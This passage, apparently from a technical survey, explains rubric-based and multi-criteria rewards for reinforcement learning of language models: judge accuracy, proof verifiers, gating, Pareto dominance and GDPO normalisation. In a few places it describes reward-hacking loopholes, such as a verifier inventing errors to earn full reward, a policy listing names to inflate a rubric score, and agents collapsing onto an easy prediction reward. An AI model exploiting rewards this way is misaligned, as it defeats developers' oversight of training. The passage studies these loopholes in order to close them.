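With the first two criteria, all three faulty rollouts get the same negative advantage. The third criterion counts the sign error a second time, so rollout 2's reward falls from 0.5 to 0.33, while the rewards of rollouts 3 and 4 rise from 0.5 to 0.67. Because 0.67 is the group's mean, rollouts 3 and 4 now get zero advantage, and training no longer discourages the invalid algebra.

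If the third criterion is instead that the solution states an answer, all four rollouts meet it. It adds the same amount to every reward's numerator, and normalisation removes it, so the advantages stay at +1.73 and −0.58. But some versions of GRPO, including the one Bi and colleagues use, don't divide by the standard deviation. In those versions, the useless criterion weakens the others, and the advantages shrink from +0.375 and −0.125 to +0.25 and −0.083.

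A criterion that 99% of rollouts meet is rarely informative, because in 92% of groups of eight every rollout will meet it. Developers can find such criteria by judging a sample of rollouts before training and checking which criteria nearly always get the same verdict. A criterion that almost every rollout meets may still be worth keeping if it guards against a serious fault that training could introduce.

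### How reliably judges apply a rubric

Even a well-written rubric needs a judge that applies it correctly. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 yes-or-no decisions about research reports and the work of coding agents. The best balanced accuracy was 94.7% for reports and 89.4% for coding, close to the human annotators' 94.5% and 90.5%. GPT-OSS-20B, the small open model that judges rollouts in AutoRubric, reached 85.6% and 72.3%. Newer models may do better, but the test left out ambiguous criteria, which a real rubric may contain.

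These error rates weaken the reward. Suppose a judge accepts a met criterion with probability a and rejects an unmet one with probability b. A rollout that meets the criterion then scores a on average, and one that doesn't scores 1 − b. The difference is a + b − 1, or twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. A balanced accuracy of 94.7% preserves 0.89 of the true difference, but 72.3% preserves only 0.45. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix this, because it enlarges the judge's random errors along with the difference.

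Judges may do better on shorter texts. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 criteria applied to reasoning. They agreed on which step a criterion concerned in 80.7% of cases. In *LexRubric* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter judge had 79.4% agreement with experts on legal answers. For financial reports, *FinResearchBench II* (2026) found 84.8% agreement between models and analysts, compared with 81.1% among the analysts. So some of the disagreement in such fields comes from the criteria or the people applying them, and a better judge wouldn't remove it.

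The judges in the study by Peng and colleagues mainly erred by accepting partial evidence as full compliance or by adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. Three of the strongest models made mostly different mistakes, with an average overlap of 16% on reports and 21% on coding. This suggests that combining different models could correct many errors. Asking the same model several times and taking a vote helps less. Most of the gain came within three to five votes, and voting can't correct a mistake that a judge makes every time.

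Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, measured this stability by having five judges score the same items three times. When the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, the least stable, GPT-6 Luna, gave different scores in 25% of comparisons between runs, and the most stable, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so in 2%. On yes-or-no criteria for medical conversations, the judges' rates ranged only from 0% to 9%.

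But a stable judge can still be wrong. One medical criterion is met only if the response does *not* ask the user for more information. Haiku correctly explained that a response made up only of questions failed this criterion, but then marked it as met. Positive wording may help avoid such mistakes. RaR phrases its pitfalls this way, for example as "avoids misinformation".

Agreement among judges can be misleading too. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the criteria that caused the most disagreement among their five judges. On summaries, this raised a standard measure of the judges' agreement with each other from 0.58 to 0.65, but their agreement with human experts did not measurably change. The rewriting model can make an ambiguous criterion clear without giving it the meaning the experts had in mind, so checking a rubric still requires a small set of human labels.

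Cost limits how carefully a judge can work. Han and Kim paid $236.69 for 129,770 calls, or about 0.18 cents each. At that price, judging 7.5 criteria separately costs about 1.4 cents per rollout. One pass through 20,000 problems with 16 rollouts each would take 2.4 million calls and cost about $4,400.

Judging all the criteria in one call takes less compute but can be less accurate. Peng and colleagues found small and mixed effects on research reports, but on coding, every model they tested did worse with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points. Even with a single call per rollout, judging in AutoRubric adds about 40% to the time of each training step.

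### Checking the errors that a verifier reports

Proofs make the judge's task harder because there is often no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that reads a proof, lists its errors and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs on this scale. If s is their score and s′ the verifier's, the verifier's reward is

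$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

provided its output has the required format. This reward has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, the verifier can invent an error, give the proof 0, and still earn the full reward.

To close it, mathematicians also scored the verifier's analyses by whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. Shao and colleagues used these scores to train a meta-verifier, a model that judges the verifier's analyses. The reward then became

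$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score supported only by invented errors earns nothing if the meta-verifier detects them. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier measured this quality after its scores had been used as a training reward, so some of the increase could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

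The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. This model also had to assess its own proof, because otherwise it tended to rate flawed proofs as correct. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the self-assessment 24%. If a proof deserved 0, the model received 0.24 for identifying the real errors and scoring it 0, and nothing for rating it perfect.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports an error. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no reported error is confirmed, the proof is labelled 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. This process replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training.

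The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, according to mathematicians who graded its proofs. For the hardest problems, it repeatedly revised a pool of proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it reached a limit of 16 rounds. These results show that a trained verifier can guide a model to correct proofs, but they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed. The verifier's analysis can identify the faulty step, but the reward for the proof uses only the overall score.

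## Combining several criteria into one reward

The usual way to combine a judge's scores on several criteria is scalarisation, which turns them into one number, most often by a weighted sum. A gate is stricter because it counts the other criteria only if the step meets a particular one, usually correctness. Pareto dominance compares two steps without reducing their scores to one number. One step dominates the other if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. If neither step dominates, the pair remains unranked.

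Suppose a policy proposes three ways to start solving (x² − 9)/(x − 3) = 8. A judge scores each from 0 to 1 on correctness, relevance (how far it advances the solution) and economy (how little work it takes). The weighted sum in the table gives each criterion a weight of one third, and the gate uses the same sum but returns 0 if the step is incorrect.

| First step | Correctness | Relevance | Economy | Weighted sum | Gate |
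|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor and cancel to get x + 3 = 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Divide term by term to get x + 3 = 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Multiply by x − 3 to get x² − 9 = 8x − 24 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

All three rules rank cancelling above multiplying, but they differ on the invalid division. The weighted sum ranks it second and the gate ranks it last. Dominance does not rank it above or below either of the other two steps, because it scores lowest on correctness and highest on economy.

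The weighted sum can also put the division last. If the other criteria have equal weights, this happens once the weight on correctness exceeds 3/8. So the developer's choice of weights determines whether a false step scores higher than a clumsy one. Dominance keeps only the comparisons that don't depend on this choice. A step that dominates another has the higher sum under any positive weights, but if each step is better on some criterion, their order depends on the weights.

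### Weighted sums

*Math-Shepherd* scored a step by its chance of success alone. *MedCoast* (2026), a method for biomedical questions, adds a second quantity. It builds a tree of partial solutions and scores each one by

$$y = \alpha C + (1-\alpha)P$$

Here C is the share of completed solutions below that point that are correct. P is the current depth divided by the depth of the nearest correct solution, so it rises as the answer gets closer. Suppose two alternative steps at depth 2 each lead to four completed solutions. Three of the first step's solutions are correct, the nearest at depth 8, so C is 0.75 and P is 0.25. Two of the second step's solutions are correct, the nearest at depth 4, so C and P are both 0.5. The first step scores higher if α is above 0.5, and the second if α is below 0.5. *MedCoast* trains a PRM on pairs of alternative steps ranked this way.

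The Dimension-level Reward Model (DRM) applies a weighted sum to a whole chain of reasoning. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, give each chain three scores:

- Confidence comes from the log-probabilities that the policy assigned to its own tokens, which are higher when it was more certain. DRM averages them over the reasoning, so that long exploration carries no penalty, and adds their sum over the answer.
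- Relevance measures how well the reasoning fits the question, any supporting documents and the final answer. An 8-billion-parameter ranking model judges these relations.
- Coherence is the rating that a 70-billion-parameter reward model gives the reasoning for consistency, fluency and general quality.

The reward for chain i is

$$R_i = \sum_D w_D\,\tilde{s}_i^{\,D}$$

where w_D is the weight of dimension D and s̃ is the score after normalisation within the group of chains for the same problem. Without normalisation, a score that varies by tens of points would swamp one that varies by tenths. Wang, Su and colleagues tried many combinations of weights on validation data and settled on 0.1 for confidence, 0.2 for relevance and 0.7 for coherence.

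They score whole chains because the right way to divide reasoning into steps varies by task. A score for the whole chain can also reflect a contradiction between two steps that each look fine alone. But like the reward in RaR, it can't show which step is at fault.

The first test was whether DRM can pick a solution with a right answer from several model-written ones. The task was to decide which of two chatbot responses is better. The table shows how often the chosen solution was right.

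| Basis of the choice | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.17% | 63.46% | 84.87% |
| Confidence | 65.44% | 63.10% | 83.20% |
| Relevance | 72.32% | 66.76% | 85.10% |
| Coherence | 78.55% | 76.35% | 85.54% |
| All three, equal weights | 77.45% | 75.11% | 85.01% |
| All three, tuned weights | 78.57% | 76.16% | 85.65% |

Coherence accounts for nearly all of the tuned mixture's performance. The mixture beats coherence alone by 0.02 points for Llama-3.1-8B and is slightly worse for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Equal weights are worse than coherence alone for all three models. The best weights vary. On questions about retrieved documents, the best mixture for Qwen3-8B put no weight on coherence, although the choice of weights made little difference there.

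For training, Wang, Su and colleagues first used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of texts instead of rewards. Given a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻ for the same input x, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability under the policy and π_ref the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the policy before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much the difference counts. The loss falls when the preferred text gains probability relative to the rejected text. DPO uses only the order of the two texts, so the weights on the criteria matter only if they change which text is preferred.

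For each training problem, the policy generated 20 solutions, and DPO trained it to prefer the one with the highest DRM score over the one with the lowest, whether or not their answers were correct. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average over 19 benchmarks from 44.5 to 49.4. Pairing a random correct solution with a random incorrect one gave 46.7. The comparison somewhat favours DRM, because its pairs are the extremes of 20 solutions and its scores come from a much larger reward model.

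Training on one dimension at a time gave averages of 47.4 for coherence, 44.4 for confidence and 40.9 for relevance. The mixture was therefore two points better than coherence alone when used for training, though it was no better at choosing answers. One possible reason is that DPO also learns from the lowest-ranked solution, and the other two scores may be better at identifying bad reasoning than good reasoning.

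In a second experiment, they trained with GRPO and added the DRM advantage to the one from the outcome reward. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 45.4 with either reward alone and 47.5 with both. For Qwen3-8B, it was 68.4 with the outcome reward, 69.6 with DRM and 70.2 with both. But Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RM-Bench, another test of comparing two responses, fell from 85.4% before training to 72.8% with DRM alone. With both rewards, it was 83.5%. Training had included this kind of task, so rewarding good reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee good verdicts.

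### Gates

A gate prevents good scores on other criteria from making up for a wrong answer. *LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train models on questions about very long texts. It follows links between Wikipedia articles to build questions that require a chain of eight connected facts, and hides the relevant articles among distracting ones in a text of about 128,000 tokens. A search agent opened many of the distracting articles while answering the same question but did not cite them.

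The rubric for each question is the list of people, places and other entities along the chain. A rollout's rubric score is the share of these entities that its text mentions, divided by the highest share in its group. This is cheap to compute but also easy to exploit, since a model could simply list names from the articles. LongTraceRL therefore pays the rubric reward only if the answer is correct:

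$$r = \begin{cases}(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{rubric}} & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the default α of 0.3, a right answer that mentions all eight entities gets a reward of 1, and one that mentions four gets 0.85 if another rollout in the group mentions all eight. A wrong answer gets 0 no matter how many entities it mentions.

Without the gate, a wrong answer could earn up to 0.3, less than the 0.7 that any right answer earns. The gate matters more in groups with no right answer. Suppose one of four wrong rollouts mentions all eight entities and the others mention four each. Their ungated rewards are 0.3 and 0.15, and GRPO's normalisation turns this difference into an advantage of +1.73 for the first rollout, as much as the only right answer in a group of four would get. With the gate, all four rewards are 0 and the policy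 learns nothing from the group.

Lin and colleagues tested the gate on a 4-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores on five long-text benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.3 |
| Outcome reward only | 53.7 |
| Outcome and rubric rewards, no gate | 57.1 |
| Outcome and rubric rewards, with gate | 59.0 |

The rubric therefore accounts for more of the improvement than the gate. The weight α matters about as much as the gate, since raising it to 0.5 also reduced the average to 57.1. With two larger models, adding the gated rubric to the outcome reward raised scores by only 0.9 and 1.4 points. These smaller differences are less certain because each result comes from the best of several training checkpoints.

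It is also unclear whether the gate helped by stopping the policy from listing names. Lin and colleagues report that the ungated policy had a higher total reward but lower outcome and rubric rewards. The higher total is expected, because wrong answers could earn some reward without the gate, but a policy that had learned to list names should also have had a higher rubric reward. A simpler explanation is that, without the gate, much of the training went into making wrong answers mention more of the right entities.

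The gate also limited response length. The rubric reward encouraged longer reasoning, and after about 120 training steps, many rollouts reached the 32,000-token limit before giving an answer. The gate gave these rollouts no reward, so the policy returned to shorter responses for a while.

A gate's main disadvantage is that it discards information about failed attempts. A rollout that follows seven links correctly and misses the last gets the same reward as one that guesses. A gate also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marks the cancelling step in the first table as incorrect, its weighted sum falls from 0.87 to 0.53, but its gated score falls to 0. Gates are therefore safest where a program or a known answer determines whether the rollout passes.

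### Pareto dominance

Dominance needs neither weights nor a special criterion, but it ranks fewer pairs of steps as the number of criteria grows. If each step in a pair is better than the other on some criterion, adding more criteria can't resolve the conflict. A new criterion can break a tie, but it can also create a conflict between two steps that dominance could previously rank.

If k criteria are independent and never produce ties, each step in a pair dominates the other with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the rule ranks a share of 2¹⁻ᵏ of all pairs. That share is half with two criteria, a quarter with three and one in 512 with ten. It falls more slowly when ties are possible. With independent yes-or-no criteria that each step meets half the time, the rule ranks 59% of pairs with three criteria and 11% with ten. The share is usually higher with real criteria because a good step tends to meet several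 of them at once.

One way to keep the number of criteria small is to choose only those that matter for each step. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2025) do this with DG-PRM, in *Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling*. They first show GPT-4o pairs of good and bad outputs and have it explain why the good one is better. Each reason becomes a candidate criterion, and they then prompt GPT-4o again to filter out vague or irrelevant ones.

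An embedding model then converts each criterion into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, so that criteria with similar meanings have similar vectors. DG-PRM merges criteria whose vectors are nearly the same and groups the rest by similarity. GPT-4o summarises each group as a broader criterion, which becomes the parent of the group's specific criteria in a tree. For algebra, a parent might be whether a transformation is valid, and one of its children might be whether a rule applies to the expression.

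To judge a step, a language model reads it and up to 20 earlier steps with their scores, then selects the parents that fit. It makes this selection five times, and DG-PRM keeps the parents that appear more than three times. For each parent kept, the model decides whether the step needs closer examination and, if so, describes what to check. DG-PRM adds the children whose vectors are close to that description. This gave an average of 3.7 criteria per step on four datasets. GPT-4o then scores the step on each criterion.

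The policy proposes several candidates for each step. DG-PRM finds the candidates that no other candidate dominates and pairs each one with the candidates it dominates. DPO then trains the policy to prefer the dominating step in each pair, given the problem and the steps so far. If there are no such pairs, the policy samples more candidates, up to a limit. In the example at the start, the only training pair would have cancelling as the preferred step and multiplying as the rejected one, so the invalid division would not be used in training. The policy can also learn to prefer one incorrect step to another if the first is more relevant or economical.

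Between 62% and 81% of the sampled steps were in at least one pair. This is much higher than the share of pairs that independent criteria would decide, partly because a step needs only one partner to be counted. Yin and colleagues also found that a looser rule for selecting children reduced accuracy. They attribute this to the difficulty of finding a better and a worse step when there are too many criteria.

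On PRMBench, the benchmark for finding faulty steps, DG-PRM raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 69.5 to 76.5. It also raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score for noticing missing conditions from 45.6 to 62.4. In another comparison, DG-PRM scored 72.3, while a vote among 50 ordinary step-by-step critiques scored 67.5 and used about twice as many tokens. These results support choosing criteria for each step, but they aren't evidence for dominance, because PRMBench has no competing candidates to compare.

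To test the effect of dominance, Yin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same number of pairs but chose them without it, matching the highest-scoring candidate with another picked at random.

| Benchmark | Questions | Random partner | Dominance | Additional right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASC (science) | 926 | 75.7% | 78.4% | 25 |
| ChemistryQA | 392 | 85.7% | 87.5% | 7 |
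| StrategyQA (common sense) | 229 | 83.0% | 85.6% | 6 |
| ARC-c (science) | 299 | 90.6% | 94.7% | 12 |

Dominance helped on all four benchmarks, but most of the improvement didn't depend on it. Before training, the model scored 74.2% on ChemistryQA and 75.9% on ARC-c, so training with random partners added 11 to 15 points. The experiment also doesn't show that dominance is better than a weighted sum. A random partner may be almost as good as the preferred step, in which case the model learns little from the pair. A fairer test would compare dominance with the method used for DRM, which pairs the highest-scoring step with the lowest.

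On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, training with DG-PRM raised the model's rating for single questions from 6.0 to 8.7 out of 10. GPT-4o scored the steps during training and also gave these ratings, so part of the increase may reflect its biases.

Dominance can also supplement a method that uses rewards directly. In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from a variant of GRPO that discards any rollout scoring above its group's average on one reward and below it on another. They trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for reasoning length. About 23% of the discarded rollouts contained exactly the right calls, and 88% dominated or were dominated by another rollout in the group. With a third reward, for format, the figures were 27% and 87%.

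GPDPO turns these relations into pairs and adds a loss similar to DPO's, so that the policy can still learn from the discarded rollouts. It did better than GRPO and two multi-reward variants with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Dominance also has the advantage that it depends only on the two rollouts being compared, while the decision to discard a rollout depends on the rest of its group. When Xu and colleagues kept a rollout but replaced the other three in its group, that decision changed in 9% of cases with two rewards and 16% with three.

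## Normalising several rewards in reinforcement learning

To train on several criteria, GRPO has to combine their scores into one advantage per rollout. The usual way is to add the scores and normalise the total. The alternative is to normalise each score within the group before adding them. The two methods can give the same rollout very different advantages.

Most experiments on this choice reward whole responses, for example for being both correct and short, and a few reward an agent's individual actions. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* instead uses rubric scores for reasoning steps, and it keeps separate advantage terms. There is little other direct evidence about such scores, so most of the results below apply to them only by analogy.

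### What adding the scores first hides

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, explain the problem with two rollouts and two criteria, each scored 0 or 1. Suppose the first rollout meets neither criterion. If the second meets one, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it meets both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the rollouts advantages of −0.707 and +0.707 in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. (The values are not ±1 because Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G.)

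Normalising each criterion before adding them together preserves the difference between meeting one criterion and meeting both. Each criterion on which the rollouts differ adds −0.707 to one rollout's advantage and +0.707 to the other's, and a criterion on which they agree adds nothing. The advantages are therefore −0.707 and +0.707 if the second rollout meets one criterion, and −1.414 and +1.414 if it meets both.

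GRPO could also preserve this gap by subtracting the mean without dividing, which gives ±0.5 and ±1. But it would still lose information within a group, because once the scores are added, two rollouts with the same total get the same advantage, no matter which criteria they met. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for scores that can take any value, a rollout's advantage depends only on its total when the other rollouts are fixed.

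The four earlier solutions to (x² − 9)/(x − 3) = 8 show the difference. The table uses the first two criteria from the example of overlapping criteria and, as before, calculates the standard deviation with G as the divisor.

| Rollout | Fault | Simplifies validly | Solves correctly | Advantage, added first | Advantage, normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.58 |
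| 2 | Adds 3 instead of subtracting | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.73 |
| 3 | Divides term by term | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| 4 | Factors wrongly | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |

Separate normalisation distinguishes the sign error from the invalid algebra, but it penalises the sign error more. Rarer faults get larger penalties regardless of how serious they are, and only one rollout makes the sign error, while two simplify the fraction invalidly.

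The reason is that separate normalisation is still a weighted sum. If criterion k has weight w_k and standard deviation σ_k within the group, the combined advantage is

$$A = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\,(r_k - \bar r_k)$$

so the developer's weight is divided by a number that changes from group to group. This can make the problem of overlapping criteria worse. When the rubric repeats the "solves correctly" criterion, normalising first raises the advantage of rollouts 3 and 4 from zero to +0.15, so training encourages the invalid algebra.

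Separate normalisation doesn't always recover a lost distinction either. Liu and colleagues give the example of three rollouts that score 1, 1 and 0 on one criterion and 0, 0 and 1 on another. Every total is 1, so GRPO learns nothing. They write that their method would produce non-zero advantages. Each criterion's normalised scores are non-zero, but the two sets are exact opposites, so they cancel when added with equal weights.

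### GDPO

The method that Liu and colleagues developed at NVIDIA is called Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, or GDPO. (It is unrelated to GPDPO, the dominance method with a similar name.) For rollout j on problem i, it normalises each of the n rewards within the group, adds the results with weights, and then normalises the sums across the whole training batch:

$$A_k^{(i,j)} = \frac{r_k^{(i,j)} - \mathrm{mean}_j\, r_k^{(i,j)}}{\mathrm{std}_j\, r_k^{(i,j)}}, \qquad A^{(i,j)} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k A_k^{(i,j)}$$

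$$\hat A^{(i,j)} = \frac{A^{(i,j)} - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}\,A}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}\,A + \epsilon}$$

The last step prevents the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards. It applies the same shift and division to the whole batch, so it doesn't change the order of the rollouts. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. In tool calling, one reward was for the format of the output and another was for the choice of tools and their parameters. In mathematics, the rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. In coding, they were for the share of tests passed and for a short response whose program passed every test. A second version of the coding task added a reward for code that ran without errors. The table shows results for a tool-calling benchmark, for AIME 2024,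 and for the average of four sets of coding problems. The last two columns show how often the output had the right format or stayed within the length limit.

| Task | Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Format or length, GRPO | Format or length, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling | Qwen2.5-3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
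| AIME | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% | 89.2% | 93.5% |
| AIME | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 50.2% | 53.1% | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| AIME | Qwen3-4B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| Coding, two rewards | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 60.9% | 63.4% | 87.7% | 87.9% |
| Coding, three rewards | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.9% | 62.0% | 84.5% | 87.9% |

The tool-calling results are the most reliable because they are averages over five training runs. In mathematics, GDPO kept more responses within the limit than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but was more accurate in only 10. Its gains on AIME are only relative to GRPO, since all three models were slightly or clearly more accurate before training, when most of their responses exceeded the limit. With three coding rewards, programs from GDPO models passed no more tests than those from GRPO models, but responses were shorter and the share of programs with errors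 fell from 14.2% to 12.8%.

### When larger weights don't set priorities

A length limit is much easier to learn than competition mathematics. In training, both methods reached an almost perfect length reward within about 100 steps, while accuracy fell. To counter this, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of AIME responses over the limit changed by at most 1.3 points at 0.75 and 0.5, and rose clearly only at 0.25. So even a reward with half the weight of correctness could still dominate early training.

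Giving the length reward only for correct answers (a gate on one reward) worked better. The gate raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training, but it also raised the share of responses over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. It raised GRPO's accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of GRPO's responses were too long. With the gate, changing the weights also had more predictable effects, and lowering the weight on length steadily increased the share of long responses.

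### A small reward in a group of failures

Normalisation can also give a minor reward influence far out of proportion to its weight. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied this with agents that carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. An agent received a reward of 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. At every step, it also predicted what it would observe next, such as its location, and a program checked the prediction. The agent then received 0.1 times the change in its prediction score since the previous step.

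These extra rewards resemble potential-based shaping, and over a whole episode they add up to at most 0.1. That looks harmless next to a reward of 10. But suppose every rollout in a group fails. Each one then has the reward R_i = C + λs_i, where C is the same for all of them, s_i is the total change in the prediction score and λ is the coefficient. It follows that

$$R_i - \bar R = \lambda(s_i - \bar s), \qquad \sigma_R = \lambda\sigma_s$$

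$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

The coefficient λ cancels, so making it a hundred times smaller would not change the update unless another difference between the rollouts then outweighed the prediction reward. In ALFWorld, that difference could be the small penalty for invalid actions. The same cancellation affects LongTraceRL's rubric reward when it has no gate.

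Wang tested coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in groups of failures were between 7.2 and 9.1 in size, with no trend across the coefficients, and the final success rate was 0% or 1% each time. Advantages can be this large because the software normalises the values from all the steps of a group's four rollouts together, and there can be 200 of them. With only four values, no advantage could exceed 1.5.

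Training collapsed at all three model sizes. Success reached zero after 30 training steps with 1.7 billion parameters, 85 with 4 billion and 65 with 8 billion. By then the policy predicted its observations perfectly and used up all 50 steps of every episode without finishing a task. Wang compares this to the "dark room" problem in theories of the mind, the question of why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't just stay in a dark room. The process reinforces itself because a more predictable policy fails more often, which produces more groups in which only prediction counts.

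The table gives success rates near the end of training for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Rewards and normalisation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Task reward, standard GRPO | 49.5% |
| Task and prediction rewards, standard GRPO | 1.0% |
| Task and prediction rewards, mean subtracted but no division | 51.6% |
| Task reward, mean subtracted but no division | 52.6% |
| Task and prediction rewards, groups of failures left out | 39.6% |
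| Task and random rewards, standard GRPO | 23.4% |
| Task and prediction rewards, normalised separately | 31.2% |

Removing only the division prevented the collapse, which is strong evidence that the division caused it. However, the division has to be removed early. When Wang switched it off 70 steps after a policy had collapsed, the success rate stayed at zero. Even without the division, the prediction reward had no benefit, since the policy did about as well with the task reward alone.

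The same effect appeared in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In its smaller version, the prediction reward cut the success rate from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division brought it back to 59.4%. Most individual comparisons come from a single run, and all use Qwen3 models. Still, eleven runs with different model sizes, coefficients and group sizes collapsed, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

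Normalising the rewards separately should help. In a group of failures, the task reward contributes nothing and the prediction reward contributes λ times its normalised value, so the coefficient keeps its effect. Wang's version avoided the collapse, but in a final test on 140 games its two runs succeeded in 27.9% and 32.1%, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for the task reward alone. GDPO's batch step also weakens the protection, because if every group in a batch fails, the batch's standard deviation is also proportional to λ and the coefficient cancels again.

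### Noisy and nearly constant criteria

Separate normalisation can also magnify noise in a criterion that almost never varies. If G rollouts differ at all on a criterion, the squares of their normalised scores add up to G. If only one rollout in 16 fails a criterion, that criterion therefore has as much total influence as one that half of them fail, and nearly all of that influence falls on the failing rollout.

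Suppose eight of 16 rollouts have the right answer, and all 16 cite the rule they use. The judge makes a mistake and marks one of the correct rollouts as citing no rule. With equal weights, the advantages are as follows:

| Rollout | Added first | Normalised first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, judged correctly | +1.13 | +1.26 |
| Wrong answer | −0.88 | −0.74 |
| Right answer, misjudged | −0.88 | −2.87 |

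Adding the scores first penalises the misjudged rollout as much as a wrong answer, and normalising first penalises it almost four times as much. Reducing the criterion's weight to 0.1 limits the damage in this group, leaving the misjudged rollout with a positive advantage of 0.61 if the scores are normalised first and 0.82 if they are added first. But such groups would be common. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of rollouts, 28% of groups of 16 contain at least one false rejection.

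GDPO implementations add a small constant ε to the standard deviation, which *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes as a guard against near-zero variance. It prevents division by zero but has little other effect in this example. If a yes-or-no criterion varies at all among 16 rollouts, its standard deviation is at least 0.24, far above a typical ε such as 0.000001. For a score on a continuous scale, ε matters only if the differences are about as small as ε. A judge whose ratings vary arbitrarily between 0.90 and 0.91 would still produce full-sized advantages.

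A better argument for separate normalisation, from the same source, is that adding the rewards before normalising them can produce a small standard deviation that neither reward has on its own. If one reward tends to rise when the other falls, their sum may hardly vary, and dividing by its standard deviation then magnifies the small differences that remain.

Several other studies support the concern about small standard deviations, although none tests rubrics. In Wang's experiment, the random rewards that roughly halved the success rate had the same variance as the prediction reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, under GRPO's normalisation, the lower bound on the noise in each problem's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. Halving the standard deviation therefore quadruples that bound. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models to write fast code for AMD graphics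 chips, reports that training collapsed when most rollouts had nearly the same reward. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation solved the problem.

But removing the division can cause a different failure. When Liu and colleagues removed it in tool calling, the model learned to choose tools about as well as with ordinary GRPO but never produced the right format, which ordinary GRPO produced 76.3% of the time. This is probably because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so in groups that differed only in format, the division made a small difference large enough to learn from. The same amplification ruined Wang's agents, but here the small reward was worth learning. As a compromise, *TRiMS* (2026) subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A group with little variation then gets small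 advantages, while the overall size of the updates stays stable.

### Keeping the main objective first

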